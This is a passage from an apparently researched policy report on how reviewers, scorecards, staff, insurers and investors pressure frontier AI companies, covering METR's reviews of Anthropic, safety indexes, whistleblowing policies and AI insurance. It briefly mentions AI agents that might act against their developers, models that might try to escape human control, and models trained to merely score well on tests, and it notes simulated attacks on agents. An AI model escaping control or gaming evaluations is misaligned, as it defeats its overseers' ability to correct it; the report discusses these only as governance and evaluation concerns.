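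Alongside that review, METR published a broader assessment on 5 November. Over about eleven weeks, its researchers studied benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal training metrics, and interviewed staff. They neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models themselves. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa reports that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. The benchmark data alone gave a figure of 1.9 in the main analysis, and 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how task difficulty varies. METR attributed about 80% of the increase by October to AI, but described this as a subjective estimate.

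Outsiders can check only part of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic said it wanted to keep other developers from using the information to speed up. This is a reasonable safety concern, but the information is also commercially valuable, and readers can't tell which consideration decided any particular redaction. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the executive responsible for Anthropic's policy, agreed with many of the conclusions and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

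Earlier that week, Anthropic had told prospective investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, concluded from METR's findings and the policy's wording that the company had already crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

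METR's review may have changed Anthropic's position within five days, since it gave the public a specific figure to compare with the company's August wording. But Anthropic had already moved most of the way to that position in its earlier filing, and a company about to sell shares has legal reasons to avoid understating something investors might care about. The May review is clearer evidence that outside scrutiny changes what a company writes, because the expected corrections followed specific criticisms.

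So far METR has reviewed Anthropic in more depth than any other company, but the practice has begun to spread. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined whether AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions, except where it said so in the report.

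### From reviews to audits

METR assesses risk and criticises arguments, but it has no agreed standard against which a company could pass or fail. Miles Brundage, the former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. AVERI wants audits to have such a standard. It designs and promotes auditing standards and leaves the audits to others.

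Its main proposal is a scale of four AI Assurance Levels, set out in *Frontier AI Auditing*. At level 1, an auditor examines particular systems for a limited time. At level 4, verification is continuous and should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The paper recommends level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The scale measures how far a reader can trust an audit's conclusion, which makes audits by different firms comparable. It doesn't set how safe a model has to be, so a company could in principle receive a very reliable audit of a weak safety policy.

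Evaluators have begun to adopt their own standards. The nonprofit evaluator Transluce wrote its conflict-of-interest policy to fit AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Among developers, Anthropic has come closest to providing the access that AVERI wants. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR and named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as further evaluators. Six METR employees received equipment and desks at the company, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September promises "auditors or evaluators", as Anthropic describes it, which allows companies to invite in outside evaluators without agreeing to a standard.

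Cotra doubts that the field is ready for anything stricter. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that "verifying" and "auditing" are premature because companies don't make structured claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute. Researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and a company's training may only have taught the model to do well on the available tests. She wants the evidence made public so that scientists can debate it and standards can develop.

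Her argument is strong for the risk of losing control of AI, which is her subject, but weaker for security and procedures. An auditor doesn't need a science of AI motives to find out whether a company restricts access to its weights or ran the tests it described in a system card. Anthropic's policy already provides for a roughly annual outside review of whether the company followed its main procedures. The review explicitly excludes substantive outcomes. Audits could start with such checks and extend to judgements about risk when the methods improve.

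### Whether reviewers are independent enough

All this depends on organisations that need the companies' cooperation. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke, and is too close to the people it reviews. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it were subject to the independence rules for accountants.

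Anthropic's rules for choosing reviewers are looser than that but do address the same issue. The reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Neither the people conducting the review nor anyone above them in their organisation may have a financial interest in the company, or family, romantic or household ties to anyone there. Friendships and shared offices are allowed. The policy also says that a reviewer's revenue and reputation shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies continuing to work with it.

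Money is a smaller problem at METR than one might expect. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations. It does accept help in kind. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and tokens (credit for running their models), which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

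Other institutes have similar arrangements, with some complications:

- AVERI had raised $7.5 million by its launch, and *Fortune* reported that its donors included current and former employees of frontier companies below executive rank, as well as a company that insures AI systems and would benefit from better audits.
- GovAI, where Williams and Freund work, publishes its approach to conflicts of interest and states that its blog posts give their authors' views. The foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has been a major donor.
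- RAND drew on gifts from Open Philanthropy for the study by Mitch and colleagues, and says that donors have no influence over its findings.
- Transluce publishes the most exact figures. In Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, it reports that in 2025 it took no revenue from AI developers as organisations but received 32% of its revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. It bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's models.

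Philanthropic money can also come from people with a stake in the industry. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy long before he joined Anthropic, and the foundation's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, invested early in the company. A rule against taking money from AI companies therefore doesn't remove every connection to them, though these connections don't show that a donor has influenced a finding.

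Control over publication is the more serious dependence, and the terms have varied even among METR's reviews of Anthropic. Anthropic could veto publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), and METR had agreed to this veto before the closer access began. For the Claude Mythos 5.2 system card, METR (2026) drafted a summary that Anthropic could then edit.

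| METR's publication | Anthropic's rights over the text | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Review of the misalignment section, 20 October 2026 | To veto publication or redact any part | No redactions, minor changes after feedback |
| Assessment of research acceleration, 5 November 2026 | To redact non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the most informative evidence |
| Summary for the Mythos 5.2 system card, 9 November 2026 | To review and edit the text | METR approved the final version |

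METR's publications are the best reply to Gyges. In May it called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, and in November it contradicted the impression that the August report had given, while Anthropic controlled both the access and the redactions. METR would probably not have published either criticism if its reviews had become only for show. Gyges wrote in September and could not have known about the second.

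But this reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because a veto can matter even if the company never uses it. A reviewer who hopes to return next quarter may soften a sentence unprompted, and the public can't see criticisms that METR chose not to make. Gyges is also right about authority, since METR can't delay a model or compel Anthropic to act on a finding. In the terms used earlier, these reviews have raised q for one unusually willing company, but they can't raise it for companies that refuse to let reviewers in, which may have more to hide.

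### What institutes can do in practice

Institutes can draft clauses that a company's lawyers can paste into a policy or contract. METR's right to disclose redactions is a good candidate, because it protects the company's secrets while letting readers know that something is missing. A clause guaranteeing access for a fixed term would also be worth adding, because it would prevent a company from ending a review early if it disliked the first findings. A company could also adopt the safe-harbour statement for outside researchers by doing little more than signing it.

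Pilots are useful when a company fears being the only one to expose itself. Four competitors took part in METR's exercise over the same month in early 2026, a small version of conditional adoption. A pilot also shows how much staff time a practice takes, which makes it harder for companies to exaggerate the burden or for advocates to ignore it.

Briefing a company's staff may be the most neglected of these steps. Anthropic shares unredacted risk reports with its regular-clearance employees, and says it wants outside reviewers' judgements to carry weight with them. They can see the evidence that METR had to leave out and question executives about it. With the company's permission, an institute can explain its findings directly to these employees, who are able to check its work.

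Research institutes don't need companies' permission to compare them using public documents. METR compared the twelve safety frameworks and showed which companies had left out conditions for halting development, and Williams and Freund traced which of Anthropic's promises had become recommendations. Unlike the public scorecards that campaigners use, such comparisons don't have to grade anyone. Williams and Freund also suggested that Anthropic could encourage the growth of reviewing organisations by committing to work with them. A useful next comparison would set out how long each developer lets reviewers stay, which models they may test, what the company can redact, and whether it can stop publication.

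## Public scoring, campaigns and pressure from staff

Unlike METR, some groups rank the companies they compare, because they expect a company to adopt a practice sooner when outsiders can see which companies have it. Journalists can report a low ranking, recruits can ask about it in interviews and lawmakers can quote it. This attention raises the outside reward r in the adoption condition. Disclosure rules in other industries, such as hygiene grades for restaurants, rely on the same idea.

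A scorecard also turns a general request for openness into a list of specific items, which an employee who already favours them can take to a manager. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) aims, among other things, to encourage developers to share more information. The press also publicises scores. For example, *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025), in *Fortune*, reported the poor grades that Meta, DeepSeek and xAI received in one ranking.

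### How a scorecard is built

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies make public about their main AI model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, which has 100 yes-or-no indicators: 34 on the resources used to build the model, 30 on the model itself and 36 on how people get and use it. Each is worth one point, so publishing a whistleblower policy counts as much as disclosing how much water a training run used.

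The researchers asked 23 companies to report on themselves, and seven did. For six others that they thought too important to leave out, they searched public documents, with some help from an AI agent. Two people scored every indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies then had a week to respond to their draft scores, and many exchanged long emails and held meetings with the researchers. On average, a company clarified, corrected or updated about 19 answers, and its score rose by almost ten points. The draft stage may therefore be a scorer's best chance to get a company to cooperate, since the company can still improve its public score.

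The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades safety practices more broadly in its AI Safety Index. The Summer 2026 edition has 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for extreme risks from future AI), governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, news reports and a 35-question survey, which five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain grades. Companies can add evidence through the survey, but the published method has no stage for contesting a draft grade.

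Because expert reviewers use their own judgment, the grades are harder to reproduce than a count of yes-or-no answers, but a reviewer can mark down a company whose conduct contradicts its policy. The choice of indicators is more questionable. One rewards companies for answering the institute's own survey. Another rewards them for endorsing a statement the institute organised in October 2025, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company could reasonably decline to do either without being any less careful.

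The index began with six companies and has added one in each edition.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 (score out of 4.3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F | D | D | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI | D | F | D | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | Not graded | D− | D− (0.87) |
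| xAI | D− | D | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | F | D | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded | F (0.33) |

Small changes in this table mean little. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI missed it by two hundredths of a point. The latest edition also added a panel member and two indicators, on serious incidents and military use. Both indicators count towards current harms, where xAI received an F, so they may explain part of xAI's fall.

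### Whether scoring changes conduct

The transparency index has better before-and-after data. Its first edition, in October 2023, scored ten companies and found an average of 37 out of 100, with a top score of 54. The second, in May 2024, scored 14 companies and found an average of 58, with a top score of 85. The third, in December 2025, covered 13 companies, and the average fell to 41. IBM led with 95, the highest score in the index's history, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. Mistral was near the bottom with 18, and Midjourney and xAI tied for last with 14.

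In the seven months between the first two editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, and every company scored both times disclosed something new. Much of this information concerned the computing power used in training, the people who produce training data, and the enforcement of usage policies. Wan and colleagues add that companies developed internal processes for producing their reports. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) concluded that the index, together with other interventions, improves transparency.

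The index did cause these disclosures, but most of them were probably easy to make. In 2023 the researchers looked for public information themselves, whereas in 2024 they asked companies to fill in a report. A company could now gain a point by writing down a fact that it had never hidden but had never had a reason to publish. Several companies, for instance, clarified that they didn't use human labour to create training data. These disclosures don't show that a company will accept a real burden to improve its score.

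Five companies that build frontier models appear in all three editions, and they ended almost exactly where they began.

| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average | 38.0 | 49.6 | 38.4 |

Amazon, which had the lowest score in 2023, accounts for half of the group's rise in 2024. The other four averaged 44.5 in 2023 and about 38 in 2025.

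The index had changed by then, which makes the decline hard to measure. Nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new and 36 were reworked. Many became stricter: a company could once earn a point for broadly describing what its model could do, such as generating text, but now had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. Stanford University (2025) also reports the fall in scores with these changes in mind.

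Some of the decline is real, though, because companies stopped answering questions that had stayed the same. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named nobody in 2025. Meta, which had disclosed the type and number of chips it trained on, now gave only the type. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, no longer disclosed the size of its training data. The number of companies willing to prepare a report fell from 14 to seven, and Microsoft, which had prepared one in 2024, declined. These examples show that companies can stop publishing information they disclosed the year before, though they don't give a rate of decline.

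IBM's score rose from 64 to 95 under the stricter criteria, and Writer's from 56 to 72. Stanford researchers take such differences as evidence that openness depends mainly on each company's priorities, not on industry-wide incentives. But IBM and Writer both sell mainly to businesses, which have their own reasons to want this information, so pressure from customers may have contributed more to these gains than the ranking did.

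Companies may also care about a ranking only enough to avoid the bottom. The five companies in the table, all members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, ranked in the middle of the 2025 index. Wan and colleagues suggest that major companies want to avoid a particularly low rank but have little incentive to be highly transparent. If so, the reward r from a public ranking is close to zero except near the bottom. A scorecard could then get most companies to adopt a basic version of a practice, but wouldn't get any of them to adopt a demanding one.

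The most encouraging safety result is on the security of model weights. An earlier scoring of companies' White House pledges had found that 11 of 16 signatories published nothing about how they kept their promise to protect weights. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies disclosed their measures against theft, and Wan and colleagues report that some did so because of the index. Anthropic and Google were among the eight, although both had cited security as a reason for secrecy on other indicators. Outsiders can now question the measures these companies describe, though the descriptions don't show that the measures would stop a thief.

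The AI Safety Index offers weaker evidence that grades change anything. Meta has climbed from an F to a D+, published a fuller safety framework and answered the latest survey. But the institute's reviewers also connect Meta's changed attitude to new leadership, and legal deadlines were approaching in Europe and the United States. The main finding of Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped promises to pause development over the same period. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry, yet Anthropic kept its C+ and the best grade for its framework, a B−. Public grades didn't prevent companies from withdrawing their most demanding promise, and the ranking alone didn't show that they had.

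One researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman, produced a third scorecard, AI Lab Watch. He announced a new version in *AI Lab Watch* in May 2025, along with a site on companies' risk assessments, but stopped maintaining the scorecard that September. He left little evidence of its effect on companies. He called xAI's new safety framework "dreadful" in a post and later noted that xAI hadn't replied, according to Reletter's *AI Lab Watch*, a listing of his newsletter. His work has more clearly influenced other scorers, since the Future of Life Institute builds on his tracking of companies' safety research.

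### What staff have won

Employees can see practices that no scorecard covers, and a company that needs scarce researchers can't easily ignore its staff. Employees' most complete success came at OpenAI in May 2024. The company had been asking departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign. Vox reported the terms on 17 May, days after two leaders of OpenAI's safety research resigned. Former employees wanted OpenAI to remove the threat to their equity and let them speak freely.

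OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote the next day that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he was embarrassed by the provision and hadn't known about it. Vox then published documents with executives' signatures. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it wouldn't cancel their equity and released them from the non-disparagement terms, except where the obligation was mutual.

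The pressure on OpenAI worked unusually fast. The company gave up almost nothing by releasing people from a contract, while keeping the terms would have hurt it with the researchers it was trying to recruit and keep. Former employees could also check that OpenAI had followed through, because each of them knew whether they had received a release. Few governance practices require a company to give up so little and are this easy to verify.

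A broader demand followed on 4 June 2024, in an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven of its 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

- no agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no retaliation through a person's earned pay;
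- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- a culture of open criticism, in which staff may discuss risks publicly while protecting trade secrets;
- no retaliation against people who share confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The letter's principles have been adopted slowly and only in part. In October 2024, four months after the letter, Anthropic added a promise to its Responsible Scaling Policy that it wouldn't use non-disparagement terms to discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns the same autumn. Neither change can be credited to the letter alone, since the scandal over OpenAI's contracts had already put both companies under pressure. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to provide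 the anonymous channel. The last principle would be the biggest concession for companies, because it would let employees decide when the internal channels had failed, and no leading developer is known to have adopted it.

In the summer of 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports people who want to report risks from inside AI companies, led a coalition asking companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. Publication lets employees judge whether a policy protects them without having to ask the company for a copy, and it lets outsiders compare policies. At the time, only OpenAI had published its policy in full. By June 2026 Anthropic had done so too, but none of the other seven companies in the AI Safety Index had. Google DeepMind and Meta had given some details in the index's survey or published related material, such as a harassment policy with an anonymous hotline.

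One more published policy in a year is a modest result for a request so easy to meet. SB 53's new rules on whistleblowing may also have influenced Anthropic's decision to publish. Publication did let reviewers see where the policies were weak. Reviewers credited the better policies for offering several ways to report a concern, including anonymous ones, and for covering breaches of the company's safety framework. But the policies had much less on how the company would investigate a report or check that the system worked, and even the best companies scored at or near zero on this part.

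### Holding a company to its own deadline

Besides organising consumer boycotts, outside campaigners can publicise a company's failure to keep its word. In February 2025 xAI published a draft safety framework and said it would release a revised version within three months. When xAI missed the May deadline, a small watchdog group called The Midas Project pointed this out publicly, and the technology press covered it. xAI published the finished framework in August, about three months late.

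It probably helped that the campaigners' demand was easy to check and that xAI had already agreed to it. It is hard to tell how much the criticism sped up publication, because xAI had also promised governments a framework at the Seoul summit. The criticism didn't produce a good framework either. This was the document Stein-Perlman called "dreadful", and a year later the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no procedure in it linking a breach of its thresholds to decisions about releasing a model. Critics can easily publicise a missed deadline, but to get a company to improve a framework's content, they need to be able to read it closely and the company needs to care what they think.

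### Whether scores measure safety

Critics object that a scorecard rewards companies for writing good documents when the aim is safer models. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns its business readers that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it can't verify most of what companies report, so it assumes that official statements are true, and that it can't assess how much companies invest in protecting their model weights. The transparency index measures disclosure by design. IBM's score of 95 partly reflects published test results on matters such as explicit content and discrimination, which have little to do with catastrophic risk.

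Scorers can respond by grading conduct wherever they have evidence of it. The AI Safety Index includes results from safety benchmarks, which are standard tests of model behavior, and these results sometimes differ from what a company's paperwork suggests. Alibaba Cloud received an F for risk assessment but a C− for current harms, where a reviewer found its benchmark results stronger than expected. A newer kind of scorecard tests only the models. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports large differences in how leading models behave as autonomous agents, with open-weight models doing worst.

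Reviewers can also compare a company's policy with what it does. Meta's whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, but the panel marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and for other cases of suppressing dissent. The panel also found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba did not match their policies.

These answers are only partly convincing. One reviewer regarded passing the benchmarks as no more than "basic functionality", and the panel could compare Meta's policy with its conduct only because the disputes had become public. The objection matters much less for a whistleblowing policy or a system card, because publication is a large part of what the recommendation asks for and is therefore worth scoring. It matters more for weight security, where a score for documents could reward a company that describes its defences well but maintains them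 badly. In the earlier terms, such a score would raise r without raising q, making it more attractive to fake the practice. Scorers would do better to mark such practices as unverified until an outside auditor has examined them.

### Companies that ignore their scores

The companies with the worst practices may not care about their grades. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the Future of Life Institute's latest survey, and neither did xAI, which had answered earlier ones. Ten of the 23 companies that Wan and colleagues contacted took no part in the transparency index. One said it didn't consider itself an AI developer, another said this kind of transparency didn't suit a company selling to businesses, and a third said its team was too busy. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia avoided being scored by declining to take part.

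Scorers can close that loophole by grading companies that refuse to report, as Wan and colleagues did with xAI and five others. Companies whose reports the researchers had to prepare scored about half as much on average as those that reported for themselves, partly because some facts are available only from the company. Low scorers sometimes respond. AI21 Labs went from 25 points in 2023 to 66 in 2025, and Amazon more than tripled its score. But xAI has finished at or near the bottom of both indexes, and the reviewers found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team, so it may also have few employees who would press for change.

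A grade is harder to ignore when it concerns a legal duty. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a campaign site, grades OpenAI on the agreement it made with California's attorney general when it restructured in October 2025. The agreement gave OpenAI's nonprofit foundation a year to appoint another director who didn't also sit on the company's board. The foundation met this requirement about six weeks before the deadline by appointing Paul Christiano, though the campaigners complain that this was the bare minimum, since only two of 11 directors now sit on the foundation's board alone.

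Scorecards can also affect uncooperative companies by informing new laws. Wan and colleagues write that policymakers drew on the first transparency index for the European AI Act's transparency requirements and for a bill in the US Congress. The European law applies to any developer that offers its models in the EU, including those that never answered a survey.

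## Insurers, investors and customers

A poor score does a company little financial harm unless insurers charge it more, investors sell its shares or customers buy from a competitor. *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (Cihon, Schuett and Baum, 2021) describes nine groups that can influence how a company governs its AI. Managers, workers and investors act from inside the company. Business partners and competitors, industry bodies, nonprofits, the public, the media and governments act from outside. Insurers and corporate customers count as business partners.

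The argument for working through these groups is that companies keep up a practice when it makes or saves them money. Public attention fades after a few weeks, but insurance policies and supply contracts come up for renewal, so a company has to maintain the practice to get the same terms next year. In the adoption condition, a lower premium or an extra sale is a reward r that the company receives every year.

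### How an insurer can reward a practice

An insurer can offer a lower premium to companies that follow a practice, or refuse to cover those that don't. It can also exclude some losses from a policy, so the company has to pay for them itself.

Suppose a practice costs an AI company $2 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $100 million insured loss from 2% to 1%. The insurer's expected claims fall from $2 million to $1 million a year. If the insurer bases premiums on expected claims, it can discount the company's premium by at most $1 million a year, half the cost of the practice. The company will adopt the practice only if it expects more than $1 million a year in other benefits.

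Now suppose the accident would really cause $10 billion of harm, while the policy still pays out no more than $100 million.

| Expected yearly cost | Without the practice | With the practice | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claims the insurer pays | $2 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Total harm to everyone | $200 million | $100 million | $100 million |

The practice now prevents harm worth fifty times its cost, but the discount is still $1 million because the premium is based only on losses up to the policy limit.

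Whether the company cares about the rest depends on how much a court could collect from it. If it stands to lose $1 billion of its own money, the practice saves it another $10 million a year on average and is easily worth adopting. Harm beyond that amount makes no difference to its finances. An essay in the magazine Noema argues that if an AI system killed a million people, damages would bankrupt the company and exhaust any plausible insurance, leaving it no financial reason to avoid doing even more harm.

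If a company isn't legally liable, its liability insurer has no risk to price. The Institute for Law & AI therefore warned, in its 2025 comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, that insurance probably won't work without liability. California's SB 53 doesn't fill this gap. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) note in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that it doesn't focus on making companies liable for harm, unlike an earlier bill that the governor vetoed, and that it limits financial penalties to $1 million.

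The discount also shrinks if the insurer can't tell who follows the practice. If only half of the companies that say they follow it do, their expected claims average $1.5 million, and the insurer can afford a discount of only $500,000. It could pay for inspections, but it would have to recover that cost from the same small saving. Real premiums also include a charge for unpredictable losses, so a practice that prevents rare, very large claims might earn a somewhat larger discount than the one calculated here.

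### What insurers are offering

So far, most of the insurance industry has been retreating from covering AI. More than 60 American property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. By April, state regulators had reportedly approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests. W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so an accusation alone could be enough to void the cover. Some insurers only want the option to exclude AI, and AIG said it had no current plans to use its exclusion. But *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that by November exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most policyholders hadn't checked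 whether theirs had one.

Blanket exclusions for AI don't reward careful companies, which lose their cover along with careless ones. Older policies that neither mention AI nor charge for it don't reward care either. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) finds that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) is "silent", meaning that it comes from such policies. Exclusions may still help indirectly, since a business that bears its own AI losses has more reason to ask its suppliers about safety.

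A few specialists do make cover depend on practices. Underwriters at Beazley, for example, ask about AI governance as a condition of cover. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which launched with $15 million from investors (Fortune, 2025), goes further and has its own standard for agents, AIUC-1. To earn the certificate, a company lets auditors examine its policies and safeguards and puts its agents through thousands of simulated attacks every quarter, according to the certification firm LRQA. The voice-software company ElevenLabs obtained the first insurance policy backed by AIUC-1 after more than 5,000 such simulations (InsurTech Insights, *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*). The policy covers what ElevenLabs' agents do when customers deploy them.

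Regular testing deals with part of the verification problem, but AIUC isn't a neutral examiner. It wrote the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance, so it earns more when more companies pass. But unlike most auditors, it loses money if an agent it certified leads to insurance claims. Its founders also have ties to organisations that build and evaluate frontier models. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, discloses in its contributor note that Dattani sits on METR's board and that Kvist used to work at Anthropic. One of Anthropic's cofounders invested in AIUC.

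These products mainly suit companies that build on other companies' models. AIUC covers up to $50 million per customer and a competitor, Armilla, covers up to $25 million. Both limits are far too low for a frontier developer. CSIS reports that OpenAI has cover of up to about $300 million for emerging AI risks, and that Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement out of its own funds. Both companies have reportedly considered setting up captives, insurers that they would own and that would have little power to demand anything of them.

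Insurers hesitate to offer more coverage because many customers could suffer the same loss at once. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one defect could produce claims from thousands of businesses. For now, Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses caused by failures at model suppliers. That may be prudent, but it would leave uninsured the losses that better practices at frontier developers could prevent.

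When developers restrict access to their most dangerous models as a precaution, they can also make those models harder to insure. An analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, cited by CSIS, found that underwriters can't examine restricted models well enough to judge the risk.

### The argument from cyber insurance

The US government has already tried to improve security through insurance. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security convened experts to help the cyber-insurance market grow, hoping that insurers would learn which defences worked and charge less to companies that used them. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue that the market grew but did little for security. Insurers relied on long questionnaires, which could establish that a company encrypted its data but not that it did so properly. Proper inspections were expensive and required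 expertise, so insurers competing for new business preferred to avoid them. Most therefore based premiums on a company's revenue and industry, and companies that improved their security paid about the same as before.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same of AI insurance, because companies have strong reasons to hide their failures and the technology changes too quickly for past claims to predict future ones. Insurers may also avoid collecting detailed accounts of incidents, because plaintiffs could obtain them and use them against the policyholder. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that only rules set in advance will substantially change how companies test and protect their models.

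Trout (2026) argues in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that even crude premiums discourage companies from taking on too much risk, because they rise with the scale of a company's activity. Insurers can also test AI systems cheaply by attacking them, instead of waiting for years of claims. Cyber insurers have improved too. They now scan customers' systems continuously and have agreed to require certain controls, such as multi-factor authentication. Trout works for AIUC but completed the research before he joined.

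If premiums depend only on size, they don't encourage governance practices, because a company pays the same whether or not it runs its safety tests. There is better evidence for requiring specific controls as a condition of coverage. An insurer can require multi-factor authentication without calculating exactly how much it reduces risk, and can check fairly easily whether a company has it. The same approach could work for AI practices that are equally easy to check. But cyber insurance took roughly twenty years to mature, and frontier models change substantially every few months.

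Trout proposes that AI companies insure against catastrophes through a mutual, a nonprofit insurer they would own together, and cites nuclear power as a precedent. Each member would help pay for the others' disasters, so each would want the mutual to inspect the others strictly. This would come close to the conditional promise in the earlier two-company example, with an inspector to make it credible. Companies would still have to be willing to join, and a developer with a captive insurer might prefer to stay out. Trout accepts that the government might have to require insurance if companies don't form a mutual themselves.

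### Shareholder votes

Investors can question managers, vote on resolutions, replace directors, sell their shares or sue, but they rarely replace a board. According to a study cited by Cihon and colleagues, activist investors launched 205 campaigns in 2019 and won only 76 board seats. Shareholder resolutions are more common. They usually don't bind the company, though managers sometimes make concessions even after a resolution fails.

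Shareholders have given little support to resolutions on AI in 2026. Boardroom Alpha's *2026 Proxy Season Scorecard* counted eight AI proposals at Alphabet, Meta, IBM and Walmart, and the one at IBM received 2.4% of the vote. The financial news site Barchart reported that Meta's shareholders rejected all ten proposals on their ballot by wide margins, including one on how the company uses data for AI. Support was higher in 2024, when proposals for a report on the company's use of AI won more than a third of the votes at Apple and more than 40% at Netflix. Those proposals mostly asked for disclosure, which investors can support without asking the company to give up revenue.

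The AI proposals at Alphabet would have failed even without the founders' control of the vote. The founders hold a majority through a class of shares with ten votes each. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) recalculated the results without those shares and found that only two would have changed. A majority would have opposed the executive pay programme, and support for giving every share one vote would have risen from 31% to an estimated 96%. Most of Alphabet's ordinary investors apparently didn't want the AI proposals.

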